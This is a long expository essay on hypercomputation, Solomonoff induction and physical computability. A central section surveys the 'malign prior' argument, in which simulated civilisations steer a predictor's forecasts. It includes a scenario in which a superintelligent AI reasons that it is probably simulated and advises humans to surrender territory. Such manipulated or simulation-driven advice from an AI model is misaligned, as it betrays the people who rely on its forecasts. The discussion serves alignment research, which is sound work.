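The question is older than Dai's story. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) quotes Martin Davis, who in 1958 imagined extraterrestrial visitors bringing a device that computes an uncomputable function.

Running a program can expose a false "never halts", because the program will eventually stop, but it can't expose a false "halts". We could require the box to state the number of steps, then run the program for that long. But a false answer might come as an endless stream of digits, and we would never know that the number had no end.

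Some claims to uncomputable abilities are easier to refute. Suppose the aliens promise only that, for any program that prints 0 or 1 and stops, the box names the digit it prints. For other programs the box must still answer, but either digit is allowed. No program can do this, because the programs that output 0 and those that output 1 are computably inseparable. But if the box names the wrong digit for a program, running that program reveals the error in finite time. The claim that the box does something no program can do is therefore falsifiable, though passing tests never proves it.

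A large enough table of answers would pass any fixed list of questions. Timothy Chow, whom the logician Harvey Friedman (2004) quotes in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, imagined a second group of aliens who warn us that the first group, who supplied the box, are charlatans. The charlatans have monitored our mathematics, know which answers we can check, and have stored exactly those answers in the box. Friedman proposed choosing the test questions at random. He believed that clever machines and subtle probabilistic arguments could verify a genuine box, and could even show that any two boxes that passed would never disagree.

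Random questions rule out a small table but not a powerful ordinary computer, as the programmer Hal Finney (2005) pointed out in a reply to Dai. If we already know the answer to a question, a computer somewhat better than ours could also have found it. If we don't know the answer but can check it quickly, the box might be using a fast method for all problems with quickly checkable solutions, which Finney found much easier to imagine than an oracle. Dai suggested choosing a solution at random and building a hard problem around it, for example a travelling-salesman problem whose shortest route the tester already knows. This lets us test the box on problems we could not have solved, but a sufficiently fast computer would still pass.

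Interactive tests can go further. Leitsch and colleagues describe one for the claim that two networks have different shapes. The tester secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles the labels on its points and asks the box which network it was. If the shapes are the same, the box can only guess, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. Similar tests exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But none can distinguish an oracle from all ordinary computers, because a finite test allows only finitely many conversations, and a large enough computer could search them for the replies most likely to pass.

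The box also cannot back up all its answers with proofs of predictable length. Leitsch and colleagues prove that no computable function of a question's length bounds the length of the shortest proof of a positive answer to an undecidable problem. If such a bound existed, a program could decide the problem by searching every proof up to that length. They suggest measuring instead whether the box's response time depends on how hard the known proofs are. They think a box that answers easy and hard cases equally fast would behave unlike any computable proof system, though this would not verify that it is an oracle.

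Part of the difficulty is that we can't recognise the evidence. Suppose an ideal reasoner gives the oracle hypothesis a prior weight of $2^{-30}$, gives the rest to M, and can calculate what both predict. It asks the oracle about a program that adds up Omega's running total and halts once the total exceeds 1/2. Depending on whether the oracle says the program halts, the reasoner repeats the question with 3/4 or 1/4, and so on. Each correct answer reveals one binary digit of Omega and roughly halves M's weight relative to the oracle hypothesis, so the oracle hypothesis catches up after about 30 questions, plus a constant. At one question per hour, this takes little more than a day. The same 30 answers would look like coin tosses to us because we can't calculate what the oracle hypothesis predicts.

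The problem is easier if the aliens promise less. Friedman's device only needs to answer questions about Turing machines with up to about 100 instructions. With two symbols and 50 states, there are about $10^{230}$ such machines. The count of those that halt fits in about 765 bits and determines all the answers, so M's total loss on all $10^{230}$ questions is at most about 765 bits, plus a constant. Taranovsky notes in *On Hypercomputation* that such a device is compatible with the physical Church–Turing thesis, can be verified, and might have almost all the practical benefits of a full oracle. Verifying a full oracle would require establishing that it still works on inputs larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

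Logicians disagree about how much to trust even a limited device. In *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, Davis (2004) thought he could write a machine of that size that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. He asked whether the device's output "doesn't halt" would prove the conjecture to anyone's satisfaction. Friedman thought suitable tests could make the device's answer to such a question more convincing than any current knowledge in science or engineering.

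A physical theory might give better evidence than tests can that a machine is a halting oracle. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether a sceptic would still reject a machine's answers if nobody had found an error in 1,000 years, or if physics had been stable for that long and explained how the machine worked. The logician Joseph Shipman had argued that we could prove such a machine correct within a mathematical theory of physics, as we do for an ordinary computer. Vorobey (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, objected that for an ordinary computer we prove the algorithm correct, not the device. A halting oracle has no algorithm to examine, so our confidence in it could be no greater than our confidence in the theory, which rests on finitely many observations.

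### A prior over worlds

The AI in Dai's story was so stubborn because its designers used the prior for more than prediction. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) describes the proposal that Finney and Dai were discussing. Every possible universe exists to a degree given by its probability under the prior, and we should expect to be a given observer in proportion to that observer's share. That share depends on the length of the program for the universe plus the length of the program that finds the observer in it. An extra 100 bits in either program reduces the share by a factor of $2^{100}$.

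Finney derived claims about the world from this, for example that a fairly simple program should describe the laws of physics and that the future should not contain vastly more people than are alive today. He admitted that Dai's box was a challenge, and wrote that unless we are absolutely certain that oracles can't exist, we should not make the prior the foundation of everything that exists. He was also troubled that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and he hoped that one machine would turn out to be the right one.

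The regret guarantee doesn't help here, because "universes with halting oracles do not exist" is not a forecast that can be scored against later observations. M can predict the box's answers well and still give this universe a weight of zero. No evidence can change that weight, because Bayes' rule only multiplies it. Someone who uses the prior this way therefore needs an independent reason to think uncomputable worlds are impossible.

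Hutter's theory of everything also needs such a reason, since it assumes that we live in a multiverse of all computable universes. The forum post *Hutter's strong confidence in a computable universe* (fryolysis, 2023) quotes his defence that assuming the world has some structure is about as safe as assuming that classical logic is good for reasoning about it. But a world can have structure without being computable. The halting sequence, for example, is uncomputable but follows an exact rule that fits in one sentence. In a 2025 reply, Gabriel Leuenberger suggested assuming only that science is limited to computable models, and nothing about the universe itself. That would restore the regret defence, but the result would no longer be a theory of what exists.

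A more modest option is to apply the prior only to the credence one gives to computable worlds, which leaves the rest without a prior. One can also read the weights as how much one cares about each world, so that a weight of zero is a preference rather than a factual claim. An AI with this preference would ignore the effects of its decisions in any world where the aliens' box was genuine.

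## The malign-prior argument and its dependence on computable universes

Some of the short programs in the Solomonoff prior M compute whole universes. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that intelligent inhabitants of those universes could deliberately influence M's predictions, which makes them a more serious problem than the aliens who sell halting oracles, whose universe has no weight in M. A prior open to this kind of manipulation is called malign. Much of the debate is about whether the argument holds given that the inhabitants are computable and M is not.

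### The argument step by step

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) is the standard exposition of the argument. Suppose people feed M data from a camera and act on its forecasts of what the camera will show next.

1. M weights programs by their length and ignores their running time. A short program can therefore run a whole universe for an enormous number of steps and output what happens at some place in it. (This uses computability, since every universe in M is one that a program can run.)
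2. Life evolves in some of these universes, and intelligent beings spread until they control much of what happens there.
3. The inhabitants discover that a short program could produce their universe. They conclude that their behaviour affects M, because M includes programs that run their universe and read out part of it. (This uses computability too, because inhabitants of an uncomputable universe have no such effect.)
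4. They work out which places a short program would be most likely to read, and write there. In a universe made of cells on a grid, they might choose cells near the starting pattern.
5. They look for other universes in which someone uses M for an important decision, and work out what data M has received there. (Here computability causes trouble, because they have to simulate or reason about someone using a prior that no program can compute.)
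6. They write out those data, so the programs that read them keep their weight while others make mistakes and lose it. When the decision comes, they write whatever will make M's user act as they wish.
7. M's forecast follows the inhabitants if the programs that go through them outweigh the programs that describe the camera directly. (An exact direct description exists only if the camera's world is computable.)

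A program that simulates another universe might be simple enough to compete, even though it sounds far too complicated. To show why, Xu imagines a programming language in which we have to type every character outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to use a single command that runs a quoted program written in an ordinary language.

A program that goes through another universe might be shorter than one that computes ours directly, because the direct program also has to specify where the camera is, and M gives a camera no more weight as a source of data than a patch of gas inside a star. The other universe's inhabitants care only about places where someone is about to base an important decision on M, so they choose among far fewer candidates. This reduction in program length is called the anthropic update. The inhabitants can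 pick their target at random, and picking one that had probability $2^{-k}$ adds k bits to their program.

All the lengths in this example are invented:

| What the program has to specify | Direct program (bits) | Malign program (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The inhabitants' universe and where to read | 0 | 150 |
| The inhabitants' decision to try this | 0 | 20 |
| Our universe | 300 | 250 |
| The camera | 400 | 150 |
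| Total | 700 | 570 |

The 20 bits represent a one-in-a-million chance that the inhabitants try to influence M. With these numbers, the malign program has $2^{130}$ (about $10^{39}$) times the weight of the direct one. If the inhabitants' universe took 300 bits instead of 150, the direct program would have about a million times the weight of the malign one. The conclusion depends on the difference between the two programs' lengths, which are large and unknown.

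Xu roughly estimates some of them. His model universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the reading procedure, and suggests a total of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He compares this with at least a million bytes for data that reveal an important decision based on M. He also guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of M that suits the inhabitants, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which together would save them 30 to 40 bits.

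These estimates only weakly support the argument. Nobody knows of a pattern in an 8-by-8 square that leads to intelligent life. The comparison with a million bytes is also weak evidence, because most of what makes the data long adds the same length to both kinds of program.

Xu answers several objections. A program that predicts correctly for years and then deceives us doesn't need extra instructions for the switch, because the inhabitants' plans produce it. The inhabitants can't see which part of their universe a program will read, but they can write in many places at once, and a direct program also needs an awkward rule to read one particular camera. Inhabitants of different universes may try to shift M's predictions in opposite directions, but each extra bit needed to specify a universe halves its weight, so one simple universe may outweigh the rest.

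### How much influence the regret guarantee allows

The regret guarantee keeps M within a fixed number of bits of every program on its list, which limits the inhabitants' influence. Suppose the malign program leads the direct program by 130 bits, and both predict the camera perfectly until a decision comes. If the malign program then gives the actual outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000, its lead shrinks by about 10 bits once people observe that outcome. It can do this about 13 times before the direct program catches up.

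Giving M more data before the decision doesn't help, because both programs predict the data equally well and the lead stays at 130 bits. The guarantee limits M's total loss but not when the loss occurs, and one false forecast may be enough. The malign program also loses no weight for false forecasts that are never tested. For example, if M predicts that a plan would end in disaster and people drop the plan, no observation tests the forecast.

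### Can the inhabitants know what they are influencing?

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist objected to the claim that the inhabitants could search for people who use M. The inhabitants live inside a program, so they can simulate only computable universes, where nobody uses M itself, only some computable substitute. Someone in an uncomputable universe might have M, but the inhabitants can't simulate that universe to find them.

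The inhabitants influence M, since M contains their universe, but they can't work out what effect on M they would prefer. They can work this out for a practical substitute, but perhaps they can't influence it. Any method that gives answers in finite time has to stop running programs that take too long, and a sensible designer would also favour fast ones. A program that computes a whole universe before it predicts one camera's output is extremely slow. The people whom the inhabitants can simulate would therefore use a method that gives the inhabitants' own program hardly any weight.

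Even if the substitute did run such slow programs, the inhabitants would have difficulty simulating its user, because the simulation would contain a run of their own universe, which would contain another simulation, and so on. Suppose they need 1,000 years to simulate one year of their own history. If the substitute reads their output in the year one million, their simulation reaches that moment in the year one billion, too late to change the output. They could try to predict that moment by reasoning instead of simulating, but they would then have to forecast the distant future of a complicated world.

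Nostalgebraist argues that one element of a search can rarely steer the whole search, because an element that understood the search well enough to steer it could replace it. The malign-prior argument requires a gap between being able to run a predictor and understanding it well enough to manipulate it. Nostalgebraist had seen no version of the argument that showed this gap exists.

Critics replied that such gaps are common. One of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust, and exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without building a copy of the government. A chess program can find good moves while treating its opponent's later moves as random. They also pointed out that inefficient predictors leave room for manipulation. If a predictor got the most accuracy possible out of every step of computation, no program inside it could predict better with the same amount of computation.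 Real algorithms are not that efficient, so a better reasoner could arise inside one.

One critic also defended treating the inhabitants as if they knew M exactly. The critic argued that they would approximate M as well as they could, and that theorists often start with the exact case and correct for the differences later. Nostalgebraist answered with an example from fluid mechanics. Air has very little viscosity, but any viscosity, however small, produces a thin layer of slowed air along the surface of a wing. A theory that sets the viscosity to zero leaves out this layer and gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

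Nostalgebraist suspected that a small error in approximating M could matter in the same way. With the exact M, the self-reference closes after one loop, because the inhabitants simulate the same M that contains them. With an approximation, the simulated prior contains inhabitants who may have to use a coarser one, which contains inhabitants who use a coarser one still, and nobody has shown where this series leads. The inhabitants also can't tell how small their error is, because M is only lower semicomputable.

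The critic agreed that this was the crux but thought the approximation was probably harmless. Another participant largely accepted the objection and said the flaw was in the thought experiment, which doesn't explain how anyone came to have an uncomputable prior.

Neth's result makes the inhabitants' task harder, because computable approximations to M can disagree with each other forever. They would have to guess which approximation someone uses, and data written for the wrong one might gain them nothing. Xu suggests a similar defence, in which people use precise historical data to choose their universal machine. The inhabitants would then have to simulate that history to find out which prior they faced.

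The objection defeats the literal argument, because nobody inside a program on M's list can find M's users by simulating them exactly. But the inhabitants might still learn enough about the users by reasoning in general terms, as people do when they forecast markets they can't simulate.

### Adversaria and Predictoria

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives the name Predictoria to the universe that uses M and Adversaria to the universe that manipulates it. He once rejected the argument because he thought M reasoned properly. If M gave serious weight to the possibility that it was in a simulation, he thought, we should too, and it would be wrong to call this an attack.

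Wyeth changed his mind because M doesn't build in the assumption that it is running on a computer. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so we aren't surprised that our data come from a sensor attached to a reasoner. A direct hypothesis in M needs extra bits to specify this. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision makers, so the hypothesis that includes them needs few extra bits for it. The comparison then depends on whether Adversaria takes more bits to describe than the predictor's place in Predictoria. Wyeth finds this unclear, but thinks the difference can't be large.

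He quotes a calculation by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws P. Writing K for description length, the two hypotheses cost

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{real Predictoria: }&K(P)+K(\text{its start}\mid P)+K(\text{place of the planet}),\\
\text{simulation: }&K(P)+K(\text{Adversaria's start}\mid P)+K(\text{place of the simulation}).
\end{aligned}$$

Adversaria's technology adds nothing to the second line, because it develops from the starting conditions. Singling out one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits, which reduces the weight of each by a factor of about a trillion. If the other terms are about equal, the trillion simulations together weigh about as much as the real Predictoria. A reply under Wyeth's post also denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one.

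Wyeth lists what Adversaria would need:

- It has to be computable and simple.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program had to spell out what intelligence is, pointing directly to the predictor in Predictoria would take fewer bits.
- This probably has to happen fairly early, because very late times may take too many bits to specify.
- The inhabitants have to care very much about influencing other universes.
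- They need enough computing power for the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other universes like their own, which is difficult because none of them can compute M.

Predictoria also has to be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria, presumably only approximately. Even if these conditions hold, Wyeth thinks Adversaria has no great advantage at the start and loses weight over time. Adversaria would interfere only at important moments with short descriptions, and such moments eventually become rare. Predictoria should therefore learn that nobody is interfering, though this could take many years. Wyeth guesses that M is probably not malign in practice.

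### The argument without the Solomonoff prior

Matolcsi (2024) makes the same case without relying on M in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines neighbouring aliens demanding territory from humanity. People ask a superintelligent AI whether their president would be happier in ten years if humanity fights or if it gives in. By any normal calculation, the answer is to fight.

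But the AI reasons that simulations of its point of view take little computing power, and that there may be millions of them for every real decision of this kind. It concludes that it is probably in one and considers who would run it. If civilisations with the aliens' values are more common than those with ours, the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would show the AI a satisfied president if it recommended giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. The AI therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, so it recommends that, and humanity loses the territory.

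In this scenario, nobody has to compute M or live in a universe with a short program. Matolcsi considers M's uncomputability basically irrelevant, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. The AI needs only reasonable guesses about them. In his view, M serves only to compare observers when there are infinitely many.

This version avoids nostalgebraist's objection, but it depends more on the premise that a reasoner should count the simulations and give each the same weight as the real case. M needn't do this, since each simulation takes a longer description to specify when there are more of them. Matolcsi proposes asking the AI for expected value instead of probability. A decision in the real world can affect a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a small simulation affects almost nothing, so the real case should dominate the choice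 even if it is improbable.

In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy also argued that the problem extends beyond M to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Such an AI can't simulate other universes precisely, but it could estimate which kinds of civilisation are common and what they want. She thinks M hides the real difficulty, which is how to reason about worlds too large to compute. Any robust defence probably needs hypotheses about the world as a whole, and her infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to provide them.

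Most participants doubt that the argument matters much for real systems. Xu, Wyeth and Matolcsi all say so in their posts, and Charlie Steiner titled his 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." One reason for doubt is that nobody can run M. Another is that a predictor containing reasoners far more capable than itself would be using its computing power poorly, so its designers would want to avoid this anyway. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, was last edited in February 2026 and lists nothing newer than Wyeth's post.

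### If our physics is uncomputable

Wyeth requires Predictoria to be computable. What happens otherwise is an inference from the regret guarantee and not a published result. If Predictoria is uncomputable, no program gives the true probabilities for its camera. Let H be an honest program of h bits that approximates its physics, and let A be a malign program of a bits. After data x, the odds between them are

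$$\frac{\text{weight of }A}{\text{weight of }H}=2^{\,h-a}\cdot\frac{A(x)}{H(x)}.$$

The true law does not appear in this formula, so it affects the odds only if it produces data that one program predicts better than the other. If the camera shows the digits of Chaitin's Omega, both programs lose at least about one bit per digit, and a malign program that matches the honest one keeps its advantage in the odds. The regret guarantee also still applies to H, so the inhabitants can make only a limited number of false forecasts.

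If the direct program, H, gives the true probabilities, the chance that a rival's odds against it ever grow by a factor of 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. This protection disappears if H is only an approximation, and a rival can then gain on it without limit. For example, the camera might film a coin with an uncomputable bias near 1/2, and H might use a value that is off by 0.01. H then loses about 0.0003 bits more per toss than someone who knew the bias, or about 100 bits over 350,000 tosses.

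The inhabitants of Adversaria never see this coin, but they can pick a bias at random and write out tosses of a coin with that bias. The program that reads these tosses then predicts by Laplace's rule. It falls only about 9 bits behind the true coin over 350,000 tosses, so it would overtake H even if it started 90 bits behind. An honest program can also use Laplace's rule, without simulating aliens. In an uncomputable world, then, the malign program competes with other learners instead of with the true distribution, and M gives the most weight to whichever best combines a short description with accurate predictions.

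Uncomputable physics could also hinder the inhabitants of computable universes, because they can't simulate people whose behaviour depends on uncomputable facts. The argument already has this problem when taken literally, since M is uncomputable and anyone who really uses it lives in an uncomputable world.

Simulation may not be necessary, however. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor suggests that aliens could turn real planets into "zoos" that resemble the early Earth, and use nanobots to intervene at important moments. These planets would obey the same physics as ours, so the scheme would work even if that physics were uncomputable. M gives an uncomputable universe no weight, but a reasoner like Matolcsi's AI, which counts its possible copies, could still conclude that it was in a zoo.

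### If the hypotheses can use oracles

If the universal machine behind the prior has a halting oracle, its programs include universes whose inhabitants also have one. These inhabitants can calculate M to any accuracy, so they can simulate people who use M in an otherwise computable world. But their universes have no weight in M unless a program without the oracle could also produce them. The universes do have weight in the larger prior over oracle machines, but their inhabitants can't calculate that prior, by the diagonal argument that Sterkenburg generalised from Putnam's. Nostalgebraist's objection therefore applies at every level of the hierarchy of halting oracles.

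A reflective oracle closes this gap, because a prior over machines that use it can belong to its own class of hypotheses. The inhabitants can then ask the oracle about the prior that contains them. Their questions have consistent answers, but they don't control which consistent answers the oracle gives.

In the discussion of nostalgebraist's objection, one participant expected that the inhabitants could send only noise. If they reacted to each prediction by making it false, the oracle would have to randomise, as it does in matching pennies. Another replied that in some cases the prediction would still carry information. If there were $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two were consistent with the inhabitants' reactions, it would convey 99 bits. Settling the disagreement would require a formal model of the situation.

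Kusum's theorem for a predictor with a reflective oracle limits the damage more tightly than M's regret guarantee because it bounds the loss on a selected part of the data, such as the outcomes of important decisions. But if the rule that predicts those outcomes takes 200 bits to specify, the bound still allows about 20 false forecasts that each give the actual outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000.

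### If programs have to be fast

The speed prior penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. In the version Xu describes, the penalty for running time is its logarithm, so a program that runs for $10^{60}$ steps has about 200 bits added to its penalty. This penalises programs in which life must evolve and then simulate other universes, but it also penalises benign programs that compute our universe from its beginning. A comment on Wyeth's post points out that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis.

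The remaining programs include quick approximations of the small part of the world that the camera records, and reasoners that draw conclusions about universes without simulating them. Taylor expects the speed prior to fail because of these reasoners. A short, fast program can use abstract reasoning to estimate how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo.

A reader of her post asked why such a program would have more weight than one that simply assumes no aliens interfere. If both programs eventually make the same calculation, the one that reasons about aliens first is slower and gets less weight under the speed prior. But a program that makes the calculation directly may be long. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the exact laws of physics take 300 bits to write down but are too slow to run, while a fast approximation takes 10,000 bits. A general reasoner takes 500 bits and can derive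 the approximation from the exact laws in $10^{15}$ steps, which adds 50 bits. Including the laws, the total is 850 bits, so the reasoner gets far more weight than the written-out approximation. If it has aims of its own, it can choose when to make a false forecast, just as Adversaria would, even if no other universe exists.

One commenter on Wyeth's post preferred the computable mixture of time-limited programs to M, but that mixture raises the same worry. Another commenter replied that a reasoner with its own goals could save its false forecasts for moments that matter and still stay well within the mixture's regret guarantee.

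This mixture also has a finite version of nostalgebraist's gap. Everything involved is computable, but no program in the mixture has time to simulate the whole mixture. To manipulate the mixture, a program would have to understand it with far less computation than it takes to run it. Whether that is possible depends on how efficiently the mixture predicts, and the question would remain open even if every universe were computable.

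## Evidence from physics on whether nature is computable

The Solomonoff prior's convergence guarantee holds only in a computable world, and whether we live in one is a question for physics. Physicists and mathematicians have found undecidable problems and uncomputable quantities in many physical theories. Such a result matters to a forecaster only if it implies that some observer would receive data that follow no computable measure. Most of the known results don't imply this, because they concern infinite systems, infinite times or exact real numbers.

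### The case for a computable physics

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. That year Stephen Wolfram also argued that no physical system can compute more than a universal computer can. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, but an ordinary program can calculate a quantum computer's output probabilities to any accuracy, given enough time. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) notes that computers made of billiard balls or quantum circuits can compute exactly what Turing machines can. It adds that each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, and that some versions may be true and others false.

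Deutsch's and Wolfram's principles are conjectures, but in 1980 Robin Gandy proved that a Turing machine can simulate any machine of a restricted kind. Gandy's machines are deterministic and change in separate steps. Their parts have a minimum size and signals between them have a maximum speed, so a part's next state depends only on a limited neighbourhood. That neighbourhood has finitely many possible arrangements, so a finite table can list what happens next in each, and a Turing machine can follow the table. *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* (2026) cites Gandy's work as an example of deriving computability from explicit constraints instead of assuming it for all of physics. The theorem doesn't cover continuous quantities or randomness, and our best physical theories contain both.

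Another argument starts from limits on information. The Bekenstein bound, which originally concerned black holes, limits the entropy of any region of radius R that contains energy E. In bits, the limit is

$$I\ \le\ \frac{2\pi RE}{\hbar c\ln 2},$$

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres, this is about $2.6\times10^{42}$ bits. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, combines the bound with Deutsch's principle and the finite description of quantum states. He concludes that the convergence guarantee applies to every physical prediction problem and "has been physically proven".

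Finite entropy does not imply that a system is computable. Tossing a coin with bias Omega produces at most one bit of entropy, but no program can calculate its probabilities. The wave function of a finite quantum system also consists of finitely many numbers, any of which could be uncomputable. Finiteness guarantees computability only in special cases. For example, a closed system with finitely many states and a fixed deterministic rule must eventually repeat itself, so some program can print its whole history.

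Uncomputable constants of nature would technically make the world uncomputable, but they would make a forecaster's predictions only slightly worse. The Standard Model of particle physics has about 25 constants that physicists have to measure. If all of them were uncomputable, and the probabilities of observations depended smoothly on them, learning them from $10^{12}$ observations would typically add about $\tfrac{25}{2}\log_2 10^{12}\approx 500$ bits to a forecaster's total loss.

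*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues against the possibility of artificial general intelligence, objects that modern physics does not support Deutsch's principle. It says that physics provides only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit only artificial or highly idealised settings. If so, the computability of our theories is weaker evidence that nature is computable than it seems, though gaps in the theories aren't evidence of uncomputable processes either.

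### A wave with an uncomputable height

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave can start from a computable state and develop into an uncomputable one. Their example uses the ordinary equation for waves in three-dimensional space, such as sound. Suppose the initial wave is at rest and has height f(r) at distance r from a central point. In suitable units, the height at the centre at time t is then

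$$u(t)=f(t)+t\,f'(t),$$

where f′ is the slope of f. The slope matters because ripples from all directions arrive at the centre together. A simplified version of the construction hides the halting sequence in the slope:

1. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If program n stops after s steps, add the ripple $2^{-n-s}\sin\big(2^{s}(r-1)\big)$ to the initial wave near r = 1. If it never stops, add nothing.
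2. The resulting f is computable. To find its value to within $2^{-k}$, run the first k programs for k steps each and add the ripples of those that stop. All the ripples left out are so low that together they change the answer by at most $2^{-k}$.
3. At r = 1 every ripple has height zero, and the ripple for program n has slope $2^{-n}$. The slope of f there is therefore the sum of $2^{-n}$ over all programs that stop. The binary digits of this number are the halting sequence.
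4. At time 1, the height at the centre equals this number, so no program can calculate it.

Nobody could prepare such a wave. The ripple for a program that stops after 1,000 steps is less than $2^{-1000}$ high, and air has no ripples smaller than the distance between its molecules. If an experimenter ran the programs for a while and made only the ripples found so far, the resulting wave's later height would be computable.

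The result also depends on how a program is given the initial wave. The page *computable physics* on nLab, an online reference work, describes a reply that Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong published in 2002. They used a definition from computable analysis, in which a program receives its input as an endless stream of increasingly accurate approximations and produces its output in the same form. If the approximations must get the wave's slopes right as well as its heights, a program can calculate the later wave. In the example, the uncomputable number that the equation brings to the centre is already present in the initial wave, as its slope at r = 1. The input would then contain that slope, and the program would only have to copy its digits.

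Requiring accurate slopes is physically reasonable because a wave's energy depends on them. nLab also lists proofs that the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, is computable in the same sense. The choice of definition still matters to engineers. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, analysed how uncomputable such slopes can be, and whether a digital computer solving wave or circuit equations could detect when they are uncomputable.

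### An undecidable energy gap

A material's spectral gap is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Much of its behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether there is a gap. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) studied infinite square grids of quantum particles in which neighbours interact by the same rule everywhere. For each whole number n, they constructed a rule that gives a gap of at least 1 if a universal Turing machine halts on input n. If the machine runs forever, there is no gap, and the possible energies form a continuous range. A program that could always determine whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

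The construction works roughly as follows:

1. One of the numbers in the interaction rule is an angle whose binary digits are those of n. A quantum algorithm called phase estimation can read these digits exactly.
2. The grid's state of lowest energy contains the history of a computation that reads n and then runs the universal machine on it. The state itself does not change over time. All the steps of the computation are present in it at once.
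3. Part of the interaction forces the particles into a pattern of square tiles that never repeats. The pattern contains squares whose sizes are the powers of 4, and each holds a copy of the computation with limited space and time.
4. A computation that halts adds a little energy. If the machine halts on n, every sufficiently large square adds some, so the total grows without limit as the grid grows. Otherwise the total stays at or below zero.
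5. Each particle also has a spare state, and the grid's energy is exactly zero if all particles are in it. The other states have a continuous range of energies that begins at the total from step 4. If that total grows without limit, the zero-energy state is left alone at the bottom with a gap above it. If not, the continuous range reaches the bottom and there is no gap.

The theorem is about infinite grids. A program can calculate the gap of any finite grid, because the energies come from a finite table of numbers. If the machine halts on n, a growing grid looks gapless until a gap of 1 suddenly appears at a certain size. No program can calculate this size for every n. An experimenter who builds larger and larger grids and waits for a gap is in the same position as someone who runs the machine on n and waits for it to stop.

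Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial, with an enormous number of states per particle, and do not know whether small changes to the interactions would destroy the effect. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) reviews later extensions, including a version for chains of particles and a model that changes phase when a parameter passes Chaitin's Omega.

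The gap of a finite grid can depend on how the particles at its edges behave. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the gap for the interior of an infinite system and proves that it is undecidable too. The paper also gives an algorithm whose upper bounds come as close to the true gap as desired. No algorithm can produce equally good lower bounds for every system, so there is no general way to calculate how far an upper bound is from the true gap. The method has already proved that the gap of the kagome antiferromagnet, a much-studied model of a magnetic material, is at most 0.94 times the strength of its interactions.

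### Computers made of mirrors and fluids

In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle bouncing between flat and curved mirrors in a box can act as a universal Turing machine. The digits of the particle's position encode the tape, and each bounce changes them as the machine would change its tape. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020) proves a similar result for a fluid without viscosity that flows steadily in a curved three-dimensional space. As a result, no program can decide, for every starting point, whether a speck drifting with the fluid will ever enter a certain region.

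These machines need exact positions. If each cell of the tape is stored as one binary digit of a position in a box one metre wide, 33 cells already require accuracy to about the width of an atom.

Quanta Magazine (2025) describes undecidability as going beyond chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows until prediction fails, but in an undecidable one, even perfect knowledge of the present is not enough to fully predict the future. That knowledge is still enough to calculate where a bouncing particle will be after any given number of bounces. Only questions about all future time, such as whether the particle will ever reach a certain spot, may be ones that no program can answer in every case. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* calls this kind of uncomputability routine because it arises in any theory that allows Turing machines to be built, even though the state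 at each moment remains computable from the initial data.

### Seeing the end of an infinite computation

General relativity offers a more direct challenge, because time can pass at very different rates for two observers. In some solutions of its equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer can run forever and all of that running can lie within a traveller's finite past. The computer runs a program and signals her if the program halts. By a certain moment on her own clock, she has either received the signal or knows it will never come, so she has solved the halting problem for that program.

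The standard equations for a rotating black hole describe such a spacetime. The computer stays outside while the traveller falls in and crosses a boundary inside it called the inner horizon. There she would receive the light of an infinite stretch of outside time in a finite period, and the energy of that light would rise without limit. Most physicists expect this to destroy the inner horizon. The computer would also need unlimited memory and energy, and a black hole with the mass of the Sun would evaporate after about $10^{67}$ years. The physical Church–Turing thesis may therefore be true of nature even if it is false of general relativity taken literally. Even in the ideal case, a traveller who falls in once and receives finitely many signals learns only finitely many answers, and for any finite list of answers there is a program that prints it.

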